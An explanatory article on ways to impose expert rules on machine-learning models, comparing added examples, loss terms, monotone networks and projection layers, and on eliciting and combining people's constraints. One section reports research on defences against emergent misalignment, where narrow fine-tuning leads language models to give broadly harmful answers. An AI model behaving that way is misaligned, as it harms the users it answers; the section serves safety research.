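With β = 0, the copies discourage any dependence on population, much as an explanation penalty would. With β above zero, they pull the slope towards β, whether it is above or below that value. In the toy funding model, whose task loss is ½(w + 1)², setting s² = 2 and β = 0.5 raises the slope from −1 to 0. But if past decisions had favoured large towns, with the task loss lowest at w = +1, the same copies would lower the slope from 1 to 0.67, even though a slope of 1 already satisfies the rule. A one-sided constraint term would leave it at 1. The official would also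 have to supply a value for β, which was not part of the original request.

In Heo and colleagues' experiment with coloured decoys, altered copies and a gradient penalty worked much better together than alone.

### A network that can only rise

A monotone network makes a falling trend impossible. With one hidden layer of K units, the score might be

score = the sum over units k of a_k × σ(b_k × population + c_k)

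where σ is the sigmoid and c_k collects the contributions of all the other features. The slope of the score against population is the sum of a_k × b_k × σ′, and σ′, the slope of the sigmoid, is always positive. If every a_k and b_k is positive, the score must rise with population at every possible input. The engineer can ensure this by training an unrestricted number v for each of these weights and using e^v as the weight. In a deeper network, every weight on a path from population to the output must be positive, while weights that carry only other features can take any sign.

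This restriction can rule out some rising trends as well as falling ones. Many networks use ReLU units, which output max(0, input), instead of sigmoids. With positive weights, ReLU units can only produce a score that rises at a constant or increasing rate, so the score could never level off for large cities.

Building in the rule does not make the model use population much. In the toy model, if the engineer replaces the slope w with e^v, training keeps lowering v, so the slope approaches zero. The loss term gave the same flat prediction at λ = 1. If the official can name a minimum slope, such as 0.1, the engineer can build that in by using 0.1 + e^v as the slope.

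The guarantee can make training much slower. The lattice networks that Gupta and colleagues tested followed the trend on every example but took about 6 to 17 times as long to train as networks with a loss term.

Experts can change the parameter space of some models without retraining them. *Perspectives* describes software that lets experts edit an additive model, which adds up one curve per feature. The official could look at the population curve and have the falling part redrawn. But the other curves were fitted alongside the old population curve and would stay unchanged, so the engineer would need to check the model's accuracy again.

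A monotone network is the least flexible option if the rule is partly wrong. Suppose funding should rise with population among towns but fall among the largest cities, which can raise money elsewhere. A monotone network can't represent the fall, however much data support it. A loss term with a moderate weight lets the model learn the fall if the evidence is strong. An engineer who teaches the rule by adding copies of examples can choose not to copy those for large cities.

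### Correcting each output

Some rules concern a single prediction instead of a trend. Suppose a model divides a budget among three projects, so its outputs must add up to 100%. A projection layer replaces the network's raw output with the nearest output that satisfies the rule. If the raw shares are 50%, 30% and 26%, the total is 6 points too high, and the layer subtracts 2 points from each.

For linear rules of the form By = b, the layer computes

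ỹ = ŷ − Bᵀ(BBᵀ)⁻¹(Bŷ − b)

where ŷ is the raw output and ỹ the corrected one. In the budget example, B is a row of three ones, BBᵀ is 3, and Bŷ − b is the excess of 6. The layer has no parameters to train. Training measures the loss on ỹ and sends gradients back through the correction, so the network learns to produce raw outputs that give good corrected ones.

*HardNet* (2024) proves that a network with built-in constraints on its outputs can keep its expressive power, so guaranteeing the constraints need not prevent it from representing a good solution. But a layer that corrects each output separately can't enforce the official's trend, which relates predictions for different inputs, or equalise group rates, which depend on many proposals at once.

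Enforcing a nonlinear rule usually takes several steps. *ENFORCE* (Lastrucci and Schweidtmann, 2025) replaces the rule near the current output with a linear approximation, projects the output onto that approximation, and repeats. If two outputs must lie on a circle of radius 1 centered at (0, 0) and the network predicts (2, 0), the first output becomes 1.25, then 1.025, then 1.0003. From (0, 0) the method fails, because the linear approximation gives no direction to move in. Lastrucci and Schweidtmann prove that, under standard conditions, the method converges if the raw output is close enough to an allowed one, but they give no guarantee for outputs further away.

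### Penalty weights from 0.1 to 100

*Physics-Informed Neural Networks with Hard Nonlinear Equality and Inequality Constraints* (Iftakher, Golder and colleagues, 2025) compared projection with a range of fixed penalties. Its projection layer uses a version of Newton's method to solve for the nearest allowed output. It turns each inequality into an equation by adding a slack variable, which measures the room left before the limit.

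Their main test was a network that predicts the flows and compositions in a column for separating refrigerants. They first imposed six rules, some of them nonlinear, and then only the four that are linear in the outputs. The table gives the mean squared error and the average violation on validation data.

| Training | Six rules: error | Six rules: violation | Four rules: error | Four rules: violation |
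|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rules | 0.00000004 | 0.239 | 0.00019 | 0.0069 |
| Penalty, weight 0.1 | 0.0024 | 0.205 | 0.00031 | 0.0090 |
| Penalty, weight 1 | 0.034 | 0.109 | 0.00032 | 0.0039 |
| Penalty, weight 10 | 0.087 | 0.025 | 0.00051 | 0.0059 |
| Penalty, weight 100 | 0.108 | 0.0034 | 0.0023 | 0.0064 |
| Projection | 0.111 | 0.0000002 | 0.00015 | 0.0000001 |

The network trained without the six rules matched the data almost perfectly but broke the rules by a wide margin, so the data almost certainly break them too. Iftakher and colleagues report that the data satisfy the four linear rules to about nine decimal places, so the conflict must come from the other two, which balance the amount of each refrigerant entering and leaving the column. As the penalty's weight rises, the penalty method's error approaches the projection's. With either method, therefore, most of the lost accuracy comes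 from enforcing rules that the data contradict.

With the four rules that the data satisfy, projection was more accurate than training without rules, and every penalty was less accurate. A larger penalty weight did not reliably reduce violations. Violation was lowest at a weight of 1, and at 0.1 it was higher than in a network trained without rules. All the networks trained for 1,200 passes over the data, so longer training might have improved the results with penalties.

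Lastrucci and Schweidtmann later repeated the distillation test with nonlinear rules. A network trained without the rules broke them by only 0.0002 on average, so the data seem to have been consistent with the rules. Their projection raised the error slightly, from 0.00000008 to 0.00000012. This fits the explanation that a conflict between the rules and the data caused the earlier loss of accuracy.

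Iftakher and colleagues ran a smaller test in which the built-in rule was plainly false. The data followed y = x² for x between 1 and 2, but the rule required y to be at most x. The error was 0.028 without the rule, 0.965 with a penalty and 0.986 with projection. The best prediction that obeys the rule is y = x, which has an expected error of about 1.03 if the inputs are evenly spread, so projection did about as well as the rule allowed. Iftakher and colleagues describe the projection error as comparable to that of the unconstrained network, but it was about 35 times larger.

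### What has changed since 2017

In Lastrucci and Schweidtmann's own tests, the rules were true. In one test, a network learned from 100 examples to predict two oscillating outputs linked by an equation. In the other, a network learned from noisy labels to predict a curve that had to stay between an upper and a lower limit. The labels tended to overshoot the curve's peaks.

| Training | Linked outputs: average error | Linked outputs: worst violation | Curve with limits: error | Curve with limits: predictions outside |
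|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 0.34% | 17.1% | 7.8% | 24.7% |
| Penalty, weight 1 | 0.94% | 7.8% | 6.9% | 4.0% |
| Projection | 0.06% | 0% | 7.2% | 0% |

Projection clearly did better in the first test. In the second, the penalty had a slightly lower error, so whether projection is the better choice there depends on how much the remaining 4% of violations matter. Both tests used a penalty weight of 1, and another value might have done better.

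A projection layer corrects every output separately, including those the model produces after training. The hard-constraint method that Márquez-Neila and colleagues tested on body poses in 2017 applied the rules only during training, to one small batch of images at a time, and did not correct the pose predicted for a new photograph. This difference may explain why their results, in which the best fixed penalty slightly outperformed hard constraints, seem inconsistent with the ones above.

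The calculations are also much smaller, because a projection layer's equations involve only the outputs and the rules, while the 2017 method's equations involved all the network's parameters. Lastrucci and Schweidtmann's method took about four times as long to train as a plain network on the distillation task, and seven times as long on a problem of blending fuels with different sulphur contents. But the plain networks were tiny, and the projection would add a smaller share of the total time for a large network.

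Their training uses the projection only when it brings the predictions closer to the labels. This is sensible if the labels obey the rule, and it avoids large corrections early in training. But it would be a problem for the official. If someone states a rule to overrule biased labels, projection will often move predictions away from those labels, so training may skip it.

### Safe examples or a KL term

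For language models, the practical choice is often between changing the data and changing the loss, because nobody can write "do not become generally harmful" as an equation for a projection layer. *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg et al., 2025) compares several options for preventing emergent misalignment, which is broad harmful behaviour that appears after narrow fine-tuning. Betley et al. discovered it in 2025, when models trained to write insecure code also gave harmful answers to unrelated questions.

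Kaczér and colleagues imagined a company that lets customers fine-tune its model on their own data. The company wants to prevent broad misalignment without stopping customers from teaching the model new tasks. The researchers tested these defences:

- A KL term with a weight of 0.1 keeps the model's predictions on the fine-tuning data close to the original model's.
- LDIFS penalises changes in the model's internal activations.
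- Persona vectors push the activations in an "evil" direction during training only, so that training has less reason to move the parameters that way.
- Inoculation prompting tells the model during training that it is an evil assistant, for the same reason.
- Mixed-in data adds harmless instructions and answers, equal to 5% of the fine-tuning set.

They chose the harmless examples either at random or by a score. For each example, the score is

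(average loss of misaligned models − loss of the original model) / loss of the original model

plus a small constant in the denominator to stop very low losses from dominating. A high score means that misaligned models find the answer much harder to predict than the original model does. To calculate it, the researchers deliberately trained misaligned models on subjects other than the one under test. Many of the top-scoring answers were refusals, which made the fine-tuned model less coherent, so the final version removed them.

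The table shows results for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, averaged over four datasets of insecure code and harmful legal, medical and security advice. The column for the trained subject measures whether the model still learned what the fine-tuning data taught, even though that was harmful. The last column comes from a separate, harmless task in which + and × swap meanings.

| Defence | Misaligned answers, general questions | Misaligned answers, trained subject | Incoherent answers, general questions | Correct answers, swapped arithmetic |
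|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.8% | 35.7% | 18.1% | 30.0% |
| KL term | 1.6% | 19.2% | 1.3% | 0.0% |
| LDIFS | 18.8% | 36.0% | 17.8% | 29.4% |
| Persona vectors | 0.8% | 22.8% | 4.1% | 34.9% |
| Inoculation prompting | 11.5% | 34.6% | 14.0% | 34.6% |
| Random safe data | 2.2% | 35.5% | 18.5% | 28.5% |
| Selected safe data | 1.0% | 36.3% | 13.4% | 36.1% |

Selected safe data reduced broad misalignment almost as much as persona vectors did, and did not stop the model from learning either kind of task. The KL term also worked against misalignment, and it kept answers the most coherent, but the model learned nothing about the swapped arithmetic. Changing its weight did not remove the tradeoff:

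| KL weight | Misaligned, general questions | Misaligned, trained subject |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 14.9% | 36.2% |
| 0.03 | 10.7% | 34.4% |
| 0.1 | 1.7% | 19.3% |
| 0.3 | 0.04% | 4.5% |
| 1 | 0.05% | 2.3% |

Insecure code was the one exception to the averages. With a weight of 0.03, broad misalignment there fell from 4.0% to 0.5%, and the trained behaviour was almost unchanged.

The KL term probably hindered learning because it applied to the fine-tuning examples, where the customer wants the model to change. C3PO's constraint terms applied to prompts that the user's feedback should not affect, and Hounie and colleagues applied their KL term to ordinary requests. Kaczér and colleagues did not test a KL term on unrelated prompts, so their results don't rule out KL terms in general. The term also didn't always prevent learning. On questions in Faroese, a language the model barely knew, accuracy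 was 44.6% with the KL term and 41.6% without any defence.

The advantage of safe data also shrank in a larger model with 32 billion parameters, where broad misalignment averaged 30.3% without a defence, 4.5% with selected safe data, 2.8% with the KL term and 0.6% with persona vectors. Safe data became much more effective when the researchers raised its share from 5% to 50%, but that also makes training longer. Most of these figures come from single runs, so small differences mean little.

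Persona vectors had a serious weakness of their own. In a test with reinforcement learning on school mathematics, accuracy was 90.7% without a defence, 87.7% with a KL term and 91.3% with 5% safe data, but only 38.3% with the persona vector at the strength used elsewhere.

None of these defences is guaranteed to work, and later training can undo them. Kaczér and colleagues cite work by Soligo and colleagues in which a KL term suppressed broad misalignment, but the misalignment returned after a little more training without the term.

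### Choosing a route

For the official's trend, the three routes compare as follows:

| | Added examples | Loss term | Monotone network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guarantee | None | None | The trend cannot fall at any input |
| Main cost | Creating the examples and training on more data | Finding a weight or tuning a multiplier | Redesigning the network, and often slower training |
| Changing the rule later | Find and replace the added examples, then retrain | Edit the term, then retrain | Change the restrictions on the weights, then retrain |
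| If the rule is partly wrong | Leave out examples where it fails | Strong evidence can outweigh it | The model obeys it anyway |
| What the official supplies | Labels for new cases, or a rule for deriving them | A direction and a tolerable violation | A direction that has no exceptions |

Building a rule into the model is the best choice when a single violation would have serious consequences and the rule is either certainly true, like conservation of mass, or set by someone with the authority to impose it whatever the data show. The engineer must also be able to express the rule as a formula that applies to each output, or as a property, such as monotonicity, that a network design can ensure.

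Examples are the better choice when people can recognise good behaviour but can't define it, which is common with language. They also suit engineers who can't change the loss, such as those who fine-tune a model through another company's service. However, the model can only learn the rule for the kinds of input the examples cover.

A loss term makes the most sense when violations of the rule can be measured and the rule can reasonably give way to other aims. It also suits a rule about group rates, which the engineer can calculate over many examples but can't build into a single prediction. If the official expects to revise the rule several times, changing one term is easier than finding thousands of altered examples.

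### Combining the routes

An engineer can build in the certain rules and leave the rest to the loss. Nguyen, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Hard–Soft Physics-Informed Neural Networks for Robust Boundary-Constrained PDE Solving*, do this for differential equations. If the solution must equal known values at x = 0 and x = 1, they write the output as

u(x) = h(x) + x(1 − x) × v(x)

where h has the required values at the ends and v is the network. The factor x(1 − x) is zero at both ends, so the network can't change those values. The equation itself and any other conditions remain loss terms, with weights that adapt early in training and then stay fixed.

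Their hybrid had much lower errors than a network that treated everything as a penalty, but two of the three tests are weak evidence. In one, h was the exact solution everywhere and v started at zero, so training began at the right answer. In another, one of the network's inputs was already the exact solution. The remaining test, on the Poisson equation, doesn't obviously have this problem. Its relative error was about 0.000015 with the penalty-only network and 0.0000001 with the hybrid.

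Lastrucci and Schweidtmann also combine a hard rule with a penalty. Their loss includes the squared distance between the raw output and the corrected one, which pushes the raw output toward satisfying the rule before the projection. In the test with linked outputs, this halved the number of projection steps needed after training. When the researchers removed the projection, these networks were more accurate than ordinary ones, but their outputs were no longer guaranteed to satisfy the rule.

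The funding model could use all three routes. The engineer could make the network monotone in population, add copies of proposals with the region switched, and use a multiplier to keep the gap between the regions' recommendation rates below 5 points. If the official later accepted that large cities were an exception, the engineer would have to redesign the monotone part, but the region copies and the limit on the gap could stay.

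## Who states the constraint, and can they state it precisely enough?

The official's rule about population was easy to turn into a loss term because the official named an input, an output and a direction. People often state rules less precisely. *Perspectives on Incorporating Expert Feedback into Model Updates* gives the example of a lawyer reviewing a model that predicts reoffending, who says, "This factor usually has limited importance for predicting recidivism."

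The paper suggests that the engineer could act on this remark by generating data in which the factor is unrelated to the outcome, or by adding a loss term that penalises the model's gradient with respect to the factor. For the second option, it cites Dimanov and colleagues, whose gradient penalty may hide a model's reliance on a factor without removing it.

### From the lawyer's sentence to a formula

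A better measure would still leave the engineer with several decisions. "Importance" could mean how far a prediction moves when the factor changes, or how much accuracy the model loses without the factor. For "limited", the engineer would have to set a numerical limit. "Usually" could mean on average, for most defendants, or for everyone except a few kinds of defendants the lawyer could name.

Suppose the engineer changes the factor for each of 100 defendants and records how far the predicted risk moves. It moves by 1 percentage point for 90 of them and by 30 points for the other 10. If "limited" means at most 5 points, the model obeys some versions of the rule and breaks others:

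| Version of the rule | Result | Obeyed? |
|---|---|---|
| The average change is at most 5 points | 3.9 points | Yes |
| The root-mean-square change is at most 5 points | 9.5 points | No |
| At least 90% of defendants change by at most 5 points | 90% | Yes |
| Every defendant changes by at most 5 points | 30 points at worst | No |
| Every defendant outside a list of exceptions changes by at most 5 points | Depends on the list | Perhaps |

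The second version corresponds to a squared penalty, which an engineer might choose only because it trains more smoothly. The third counts defendants, so it needs a differentiable surrogate.

The versions differ in how they treat the ten defendants with large changes. The lawyer may have said "usually" because the factor does matter for people like them, in which case a penalty on every change would remove an effect the lawyer wanted to keep. Or those ten predictions may be the mistakes that prompted the remark. The engineer can find out by showing the lawyer a few of these cases.

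The remark could also be a factual claim or an instruction. If the lawyer is describing what predicts reoffending, the engineer can check the claim against the data. If the lawyer means that courts should give the factor little weight, evidence that it predicts reoffending doesn't show that the lawyer is wrong.

### Asking for a rule

*Perspectives on Incorporating Expert Feedback into Model Updates* gives two possible reasons why researchers have seldom asked people outside engineering for constraints. A model's general properties may be harder to show people than its behaviour on particular cases. People may also find it hard to state a constraint mathematically, especially one based on ethics or social norms.

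The paper contrasts open-ended questions with forced-choice questions, which offer a list of options. An open-ended question lets experts say anything, but they must decide for themselves which aspects of the model's behaviour to comment on, and an answer such as "I don't trust it" may not point to any change. With a forced-choice question, the engineer could ask the lawyer to choose between the first and fourth versions in the table, and either answer would lead directly to a formula. However, the lawyer can't choose a version that the engineer didn't think of, so it makes sense to start with an open-ended question and use forced choices to settle the details.

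Some experts can't state a rule at all. In another of the paper's scenarios, the lawyer has only a general sense of what the model should not do, so the paper suggests asking the lawyer a series of questions about pairs of people.

### Learning a rule from judgements

This approach relies on the idea that a model should treat similar people similarly, known as individual fairness. It has three steps:

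1. Show people pairs of cases and ask whether the model should treat the two alike.
2. Fit a function d(x, x′) that is small for pairs that people call alike and larger for other pairs.
3. Penalise the model when its predictions for two cases differ by more than d:

R = the average over pairs of max(0, |f(x) − f(x′)| − d(x, x′))

In a simple version, d is a weighted sum of the differences between two people's features. If the lawyer keeps saying that defendants who differ only in the disputed factor deserve the same treatment, the fitted weight on that factor falls towards zero. If d is 0.02 for one such pair and the model predicts risks of 30% and 60%, the violation is 0.30 − 0.02 = 0.28.

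*Metric Learning for Individual Fairness* (2019) assumes that people can recognise fairness but may not be able to describe it. It relies mainly on relative comparisons, such as whether A is more like B or C, because few people are used to giving consistent numerical distances. *Operationalizing Individual Fairness with Pairwise Fair Representations* (2019) asks people only which individuals are equally deserving, and treats their answers as subjective, noisy and incomplete.

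In *Human-Guided Fair Classification for Natural Language Processing*, Dorner, Peychev and colleagues (2022) carried out the whole process for a model that detects toxic online comments. They generated 100,000 pairs of comments that differed in the group mentioned, by swapping words or having language models rewrite the text. They then asked American crowdworkers whether it would be unfair to delete one comment in a pair but not the other. They asked 1,000 questions in each of six rounds, choosing questions for which the current similarity function's prediction was uncertain, and obtained 5,490 usable judgements.

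The learned function was not very accurate. On 500 test pairs, it matched the majority of five workers 81.1% of the time, but always answering "alike" would have scored 78.8%. It caught only 28.6% of the pairs that most workers thought could be treated differently. Some of these pairs were subtle. For example, workers often objected to replacing "you boys" with "you Hindus", because the new comment could sound mocking.

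Dorner and colleagues used the function to discard unsuitable pairs, then trained the toxicity model with a penalty for scoring the two comments in each remaining pair differently. The table shows how often the model gave both comments the same label in test pairs that people had judged alike, and its accuracy averaged over toxic and harmless comments.

| Pairs used in the constraint term | Same verdict | Balanced accuracy |
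|---|---|---|
| None | 82.1% | 88.2% |
| Word swaps from a list of 50 terms | 92.8% | 87.1% |
| Word swaps from a longer list | 95.8% | 87.2% |
| All generated pairs | 96.5% | 85.9% |
| Pairs kept by the learned function | 97.4% | 85.9% |

Most of the improvement came from swapping words on a list, which required no judgements about pairs. Dorner and colleagues found no clear gain from filtering, probably because most of the generated pairs were already suitable. When they added 10,000 bad pairs, each matching a toxic comment with a harmless one, filtering raised balanced accuracy from 71.1% to 79.3%, though the unfiltered results varied widely between runs. Human judgements therefore seem most useful when many of the candidate constraints are wrong. They were also needed to test how well the word lists worked.

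Engineers may be able to use judgements that people have already made. In *An Empirical Study on Learning Fairness Metrics for COMPAS Data*, Wang, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2019) asked 20 Americans who reported having served on a jury to rate 200 defendants' risk of reoffending. The researchers treated defendants with similar ratings as similar, and used the ratings to learn a measure of distance between defendants. The learned distances matched unseen comparisons clearly better than ordinary distance did, but were only slightly better at predicting the ratings. This approach assumes that a juror's risk ratings reveal their view of fairness. If jurors wrongly think that a factor raises risk, the learned distance will include that mistake.

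### Language models as translators

A language model could translate an expert's sentence into a formula. Bortolotti, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-Formalizing Neuro-Symbolic Predictors*, tested this on 18 tasks, including sudoku, driving scenes and sums of handwritten digits. Each language model received a description of the rule and a list of the variables. The researchers then compared the combinations of values that its formula allowed with those allowed by the correct one, so a formula could use different wording and still count as right. These are the results for three open-weight models with detailed descriptions, step-by-step reasoning and output written as Python code:

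| Language model | Exactly right | Usable but wrong | No usable result |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 16 | 2 | 0 |
| olmo3-32b-think | 11 | 1 | 6 |
| qwen3-8b | 10 | 1 | 7 |

Less detailed descriptions made the translations worse. gpt-oss-120b produced no usable formula for two tasks, and its formula for another driving task allowed 77 times as many combinations as the correct one. Models usually left out parts of the rule. In one task, gpt-oss-120b omitted 5 of the 25 variables.

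Bortolotti and colleagues also used the formulas in a semantic loss with a fixed weight of 1. On a sushi-ranking task, a correct formula from gpt-oss-120b raised the share of predictions that obeyed the true rule from 6% to 97%. On sudoku, the share rose only from 11% to 27%, so most predictions can still break the rule even when the translation is perfect.

Formulas that were too strict did more harm than ones that were too permissive. One formula from qwen3-8b allowed only 2% of the valid combinations, and training with it reduced the share of predictions that obeyed the true rule from 66% to 43%. On a map pathfinding task, two models' formulas allowed 1.75 times too many combinations, but compliance still rose slightly. F1 rose 7 points with one of these formulas and fell 16 with the other. Bortolotti and colleagues suggest that the labels make up for a permissive formula by teaching the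 model to avoid the invalid combinations. The labels wouldn't help an official who states a rule to overrule them, because the model could learn the unwanted pattern wherever the formula allowed it.

Nafar, Chigurupati and colleagues (2026), in *An Agentic Framework for Neuro-Symbolic Programming*, tested a system in which several language-model agents draft, run and review a whole training program, including its logical constraints. Over 36 attempts at 12 tasks, the share of drafts with the right concepts and constraints ranged from 69% for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning to 97% for Kimi K2. Removing the agents that ran and reviewed the code cut the share from 86% to 61% for GPT-5 with low reasoning. In a trial, nine people, five of whom had never used the programming library, completed 26 of 27 programs, mostly in 10 to 15 minutes.

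A formula or program can be well formed and still mean the wrong thing. In the same study, a general coding assistant was supposed to make each paper's detailed topic agree with its broad one, but it defined the two separately and omitted the rule connecting them. Such errors can be common in temporal logic, a formal language for rules about the order of events. *NeuroNL2LTL* (2026) reports that 93.7% of its system's formulas were well formed but only 27.8% had the intended meaning. General models from 2024 got the meaning right only 7% to 15% of the time. On a different set of software requirements, *Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification* (2025) reports that 88.4% of translations had the correct meaning, using a method that first breaks each requirement into parts. *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) reports encouraging accuracy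 but recommends that a person check any rule that depends on someone's role.

All these tests assume that a correct translation exists, but the lawyer's sentence has several reasonable ones. If a language model returned only one, that formula would fix the measure, the limit and the exceptions, and the lawyer might not be told that there were other options. An engineer could instead ask the model for several formulas, find defendants for whom they give different results, and ask the lawyer about those cases, so that the lawyer would not have to read any logic.

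### When people disagree

Several people may state different rules, and the engineer has to combine them. Suppose one official wants funding to rise with population and another wants it to fall. Averaging their two constraint terms gives half the absolute slope. This is lowest when population has no effect on funding, which neither official asked for.

If people agree on the measure but not the limit, the result depends on how their answers are combined. Suppose three officials would accept gaps of up to 2, 5 and 14 points between north and south. The median limit is 5. The mean is 7, but one official can shift it by naming an extreme number. If each official gets a separate constraint, the strictest official sets the limit at 2, because a model that meets that limit also meets the others.

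Majority voting can hide disagreement. In Dorner and colleagues' test set, 70.9% of individual answers favoured equal treatment, but the majority favoured it for 78.8% of pairs. The researchers mention that one could instead require equal treatment whenever at least one person asks for it. If each of five workers has a 30% chance of asking for it, a pair becomes a constraint 16% of the time under majority voting and 83% of the time under the alternative. The researchers also asked the workers in their study what the average American would think, which may differ from what the workers themselves or the people mentioned in the comments would think.

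*An Algorithmic Framework for Fairness Elicitation* (Jung, Kearns and colleagues, 2019) gives more weight to constraints that more people support. It allows the predictions for a pair of people to differ by a set amount, and multiplies any excess by the share of respondents who asked for that constraint. Training must keep the average weighted excess below a second limit. If nine out of ten respondents support one constraint and one supports another, an excess of 20 points counts as 18 for the first and 2 for the second, so training will tend to break the second constraint first. This is reasonable if the one supporter misunderstood the question, but less so if that person is the only respondent who has been a defendant.

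The researchers tried the framework with 43 undergraduates, who each judged 50 random pairs of defendants from Florida and together produced 1,432 constraints. They enforced these constraints directly instead of fitting a similarity function. When they trained a separate model on each student's constraints, the effect on accuracy varied greatly. Among students with about 16 constraints each, the models' error rates differed by up to 8 points, so the effect on accuracy depended on which pairs a student chose as well as how many. These results come from the training data, and the students were not people whom such predictions would affect.

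*Perspectives on Incorporating Expert Feedback into Model Updates* calls every method of combining feedback value-laden, because each can favour some experts over others. Setting a limit is also value-laden, even when only one person sets it. In Wang and colleagues' study, one former juror would have granted bail to 76.5% of the defendants they rated extremely likely to reoffend, while others would have granted it to none of the defendants they rated that way. How likely a defendant is to reoffend is a factual question, but deciding how much risk justifies keeping someone in jail means weighing the defendant's liberty against the safety of others.

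An engineer can inform that decision by training models at several limits and plotting the error at each, as Jung and colleagues did for each student. For some students, a small increase in error allowed a large reduction in unfairness, while for others the two changed in proportion. The official might see such a curve and accept a gap of 8 points instead of 5, but southern applicants who would lose funding because of the extra 3 points could see the same curve and disagree.
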